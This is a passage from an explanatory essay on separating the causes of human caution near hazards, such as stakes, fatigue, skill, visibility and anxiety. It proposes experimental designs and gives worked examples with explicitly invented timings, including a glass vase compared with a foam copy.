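Someone who can't see a hazard clearly has to allow for being wrong about where it is, so she may keep a wider margin even though she has no more to lose than someone who sees it clearly. The people who reached around an obstacle they saw less clearly also kept a wider margin.

Anxiety is harder to recognize because it can change movement in opposite directions. People on a high walkway kept away from the edge, but a threatening object may attract the hand. In *Wing-shaped walls*, people moved a stylus past obstacles drawn on a flat surface. They often moved more slowly when the obstacles pointed toward them, but their paths shifted toward the obstacles and they touched the ends more often. The proposed explanation is that pointed shapes look threatening and draw attention. If so, a threat can make a person slower and also less safe, much as the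 monkeys were when they choked under pressure.

### Expected signatures

The table shows how each cause should appear in a recording. E marks entries with at least some experimental evidence, and P marks predictions.

| Cause | Where the slowing appears | Fades with practice? | Grows with time on task? | Variability or errors | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher stakes | Near the hazard (P) | Not fully (P) | No (P) | Usually fall (E) | Wider (E) |
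| Tired muscles | Everywhere (P) | Partly (E) | Yes, in heavy work (P) | Often rise (E) | Wider, if the person allows for errors (P) |
| Tired mind | Everywhere (E) | No (P) | Sometimes (E) | Mixed (E) | Narrower, if attention lapses (P) |
| Lack of skill | Throughout the task (P) | Yes, over days (E) | No (P) | High, then fall (E) | Wide, then narrower (E) |
| Unfamiliarity | With the new object or controls (P) | Yes (E) | No (P) | High, then fall (E) | Wide, then narrower (P) |
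| Age | Everywhere (P) | Not fully (P) | No (P) | Higher (E) | Wider (E) |
| Individual pace | Everywhere (E) | No (E) | No (P) | No fixed pattern (P) | No fixed pattern (P) |
| Poor visibility | Where it is hard to see (P) | A little (P) | No (P) | Rise (P) | Wider (E) |
| Anxiety | Near the threat (P) | Often (E) | No (P) | Mixed (E) | Wider or narrower (E) |

Most entries in the second column are predictions, because hardly any of the experiments on fatigue, skill or age included a hazard. A tired person might slow down equally everywhere, or save her effort for places where a mistake would matter.

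Even if every entry is right, some causes look alike. People slow down and leave a wider margin near a dark corner or a valuable laptop, and neither effect fades much. Variability should distinguish the two, since poor light makes movements less precise. But someone who slows down just enough to make up for the poor light would be as precise as usual, and an observer could then mistake the darkness for high stakes. Lighting the corner beforehand is much easier than correcting for this afterward.

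### Designing a test

An experimenter can rule out many of these causes in advance. To find a person's usual pace, she can have the person carry the same cup over the same distance with nothing nearby. These baseline trips should continue throughout the session, since the person's pace at the start is a poor guide to their pace an hour later.

She should also set up the hazard on randomly chosen trips. If the hazardous trips all came last, fatigue would make the hazard seem worse than it is. If they all came first, unfamiliarity might do the same.

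The trips need to be equally difficult in other respects. In *Disentangling the effects of metabolic cost and accuracy on movement speed*, people moved more slowly when they had to stop inside an arc one centimeter deep than when the target was less demanding. Extra weight also slowed them, even when the task already required precision. So the cup should weigh the same on every trip, and the gap should stay the same width when another object replaces the laptop.

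Recording several measures at once helps with any remaining differences. Mental fatigue may show in the delay before a movement even when it doesn't show in the movement itself. Counting contacts shows whether slowing down made the person safer. *Blindness enhances auditory obstacle circumvention* provides useful measures for people walking past an obstacle, including the distance between shoulder and obstacle at the moment of passing, the time taken over the last meter, and the number of times the person switched between speeding up and slowing down. A cautious person might make one smooth detour, while someone unsure where the obstacle is might keep correcting her speed.

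### A worked example

Suppose an experimenter films one person on two routes of the same length, one of which passes a hazard. The times here are invented.

| | Safe route | Hazardous route | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the session | 2.0 s | 2.6 s | 0.6 s | 1.30 |
| Late in the session | 2.4 s | 3.1 s | 0.7 s | 1.29 |

Fatigue slows a person by about 20% on both the safe and the hazardous route, so the ratio between her times on the two stays near 1.3. The similar slowing on the safe route rules out a more serious hazard as the cause, but an observer who watched only the hazardous route would see her take half a second longer and might think the danger had grown.

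The order of the trips strongly affects the ratio. If all the safe trips had come early and all the hazardous ones late, the ratio would have been 3.1 to 2.0, or 1.55. With the order reversed, it would have been 2.6 to 2.4, or 1.08, and the hazard would have seemed to have little effect.

Using a ratio assumes that fatigue lengthens every movement by the same percentage. But if fatigue mostly delays the start, as in the mouse experiment, it might add 0.4 seconds to each trip. The late hazardous trip would then take 3.0 seconds, and the ratio would fall to 1.25 even though she was just as careful.

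To find out which is right, the experimenter could time the delay and the movement separately. If she had only total times, and single trips varied with a standard deviation of 0.2 seconds, she would need about 45 early trips and 45 late trips on each route. Making all 180 trips would tire the person further.

A steady ratio also does not prove that fatigue left the person's care unchanged. Csathó and colleagues note that extra effort to make up for fatigue is especially important when safety is at stake. A tired person might therefore let her pace drop on the safe route but concentrate beside the hazard. The ratio could then go up or down without any change in how bad an accident would be.

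### Separating probability from severity with a vase and its copy

Even a perfectly measured ratio of 1.3 would reflect both how likely the person thought she was to hit something and how bad that would be, since either can make her slow down.

The experimenter can separate them by keeping the route the same and changing only the object beside it. On some trips the object is a glass vase, and on others it is a foam copy of the same size and shape in the same spot. If the person moves the same way, she is equally likely to hit either one, but only the glass can break. The following times are also invented.

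| Beside the route | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.0 s | 2.4 s |
| Foam copy | 2.3 s | 2.75 s |
| Glass vase | 2.6 s | 3.1 s |

Early in the session, the person takes 0.3 seconds longer to move past the foam than to move when there is no object. This delay comes from steering around the foam and from any dislike of knocking it over. She takes another 0.3 seconds to move past the glass, and only this additional time is due to the greater severity of knocking over the glass.

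To convert these extra 0.3 seconds into a difference in stakes, the experimenter needs the failure curve, which shows how the chance of contact falls as people take longer. If every extra 0.1 seconds halves that chance, the person has taken three more units of care, one for each halving, so hitting the glass is eight times as bad for her as hitting the foam. If each halving takes 0.15 seconds, it is only four times as bad. The experimenter can measure the curve without breaking anything by having people pass the foam copy at different speeds and counting how often they hit it.

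She would have to measure the curve again late in the session. By then the person takes 0.35 seconds longer to move past the glass than past the foam. If she still used the early figure of 0.1 seconds per halving, she would conclude that the glass is about 11 times as bad as the foam, when each halving may just be taking longer because the person is tired.

Researchers have already run simpler versions of this comparison. In *The influence of object identity on obstacle avoidance reaching behaviour*, the full or empty glass stood about halfway between the hand and the target. *Obstacle avoidance involves ventral stream functioning* (2009) also used a glass with or without water, and found that the water affected how far 19 people's hands veered. In *Speeded Reaching Movements around Invisible Obstacles*, people lost points for hitting an obstacle they couldn't see, whose edge was always 6.6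 millimeters to the side of the target. With a setup like that, an experimenter could raise the penalty in several steps without moving anything, which isn't possible with a vase.

The foam copy has to look like the glass, because *The Effect of Similarity* found that people's hands took a different path around an obstacle depending on whether it was the same color as the target. The copy should also be heavy enough that it topples no more easily than the glass. The two would then be hard to tell apart, so the person could handle both beforehand, and the experimenter could tell her before each trip which one was on the desk.

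Her extra care around the vase, compared with the glass, still doesn't show what the vase is worth to her. A light touch might break the vase but leave the glass standing, so the extra care reflects both how likely a touch is to break the vase and how bad that would be. It would help to also watch her move around a cheap glass vase that is just as fragile. Any extra care she took with the valuable vase would then reflect the greater loss if it broke.

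### When the person is wrong about the danger

All of these comparisons measure the danger as the person sees it. If she thinks a collision is eight times as likely as it is, an observer who uses the true odds will overestimate the loss by a factor of eight.

Comparing the vase with its copy removes this mistake, as long as she is equally wrong about both. The comparison doesn't help if she overestimates how fragile the glass is, or doesn't know that the vase is a valuable antique. In the second case, she will pass it as casually as she would pass a vase from a discount store. A robot that learned from her would do the same, even if it perfectly estimated what she thought she could lose.

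Experience corrects such mistakes slowly, because careful people rarely have accidents. If a person hits the vase once in 1,000 trips, she has about an even chance of making 700 trips without touching it. She could believe for years that the danger is ten times greater or smaller than it is. More recordings of her would then make the observer more confident in the wrong answer.

The experimenter could instead ask her what she thinks the vase is worth and how often she expects to hit it, then tell her the true figures and film her again. If she changes her pace, her earlier movements reflected her mistake. If she doesn't, the observer still can't be sure she was right, because people who are afraid of heights often keep creeping along a balcony they know is safe.
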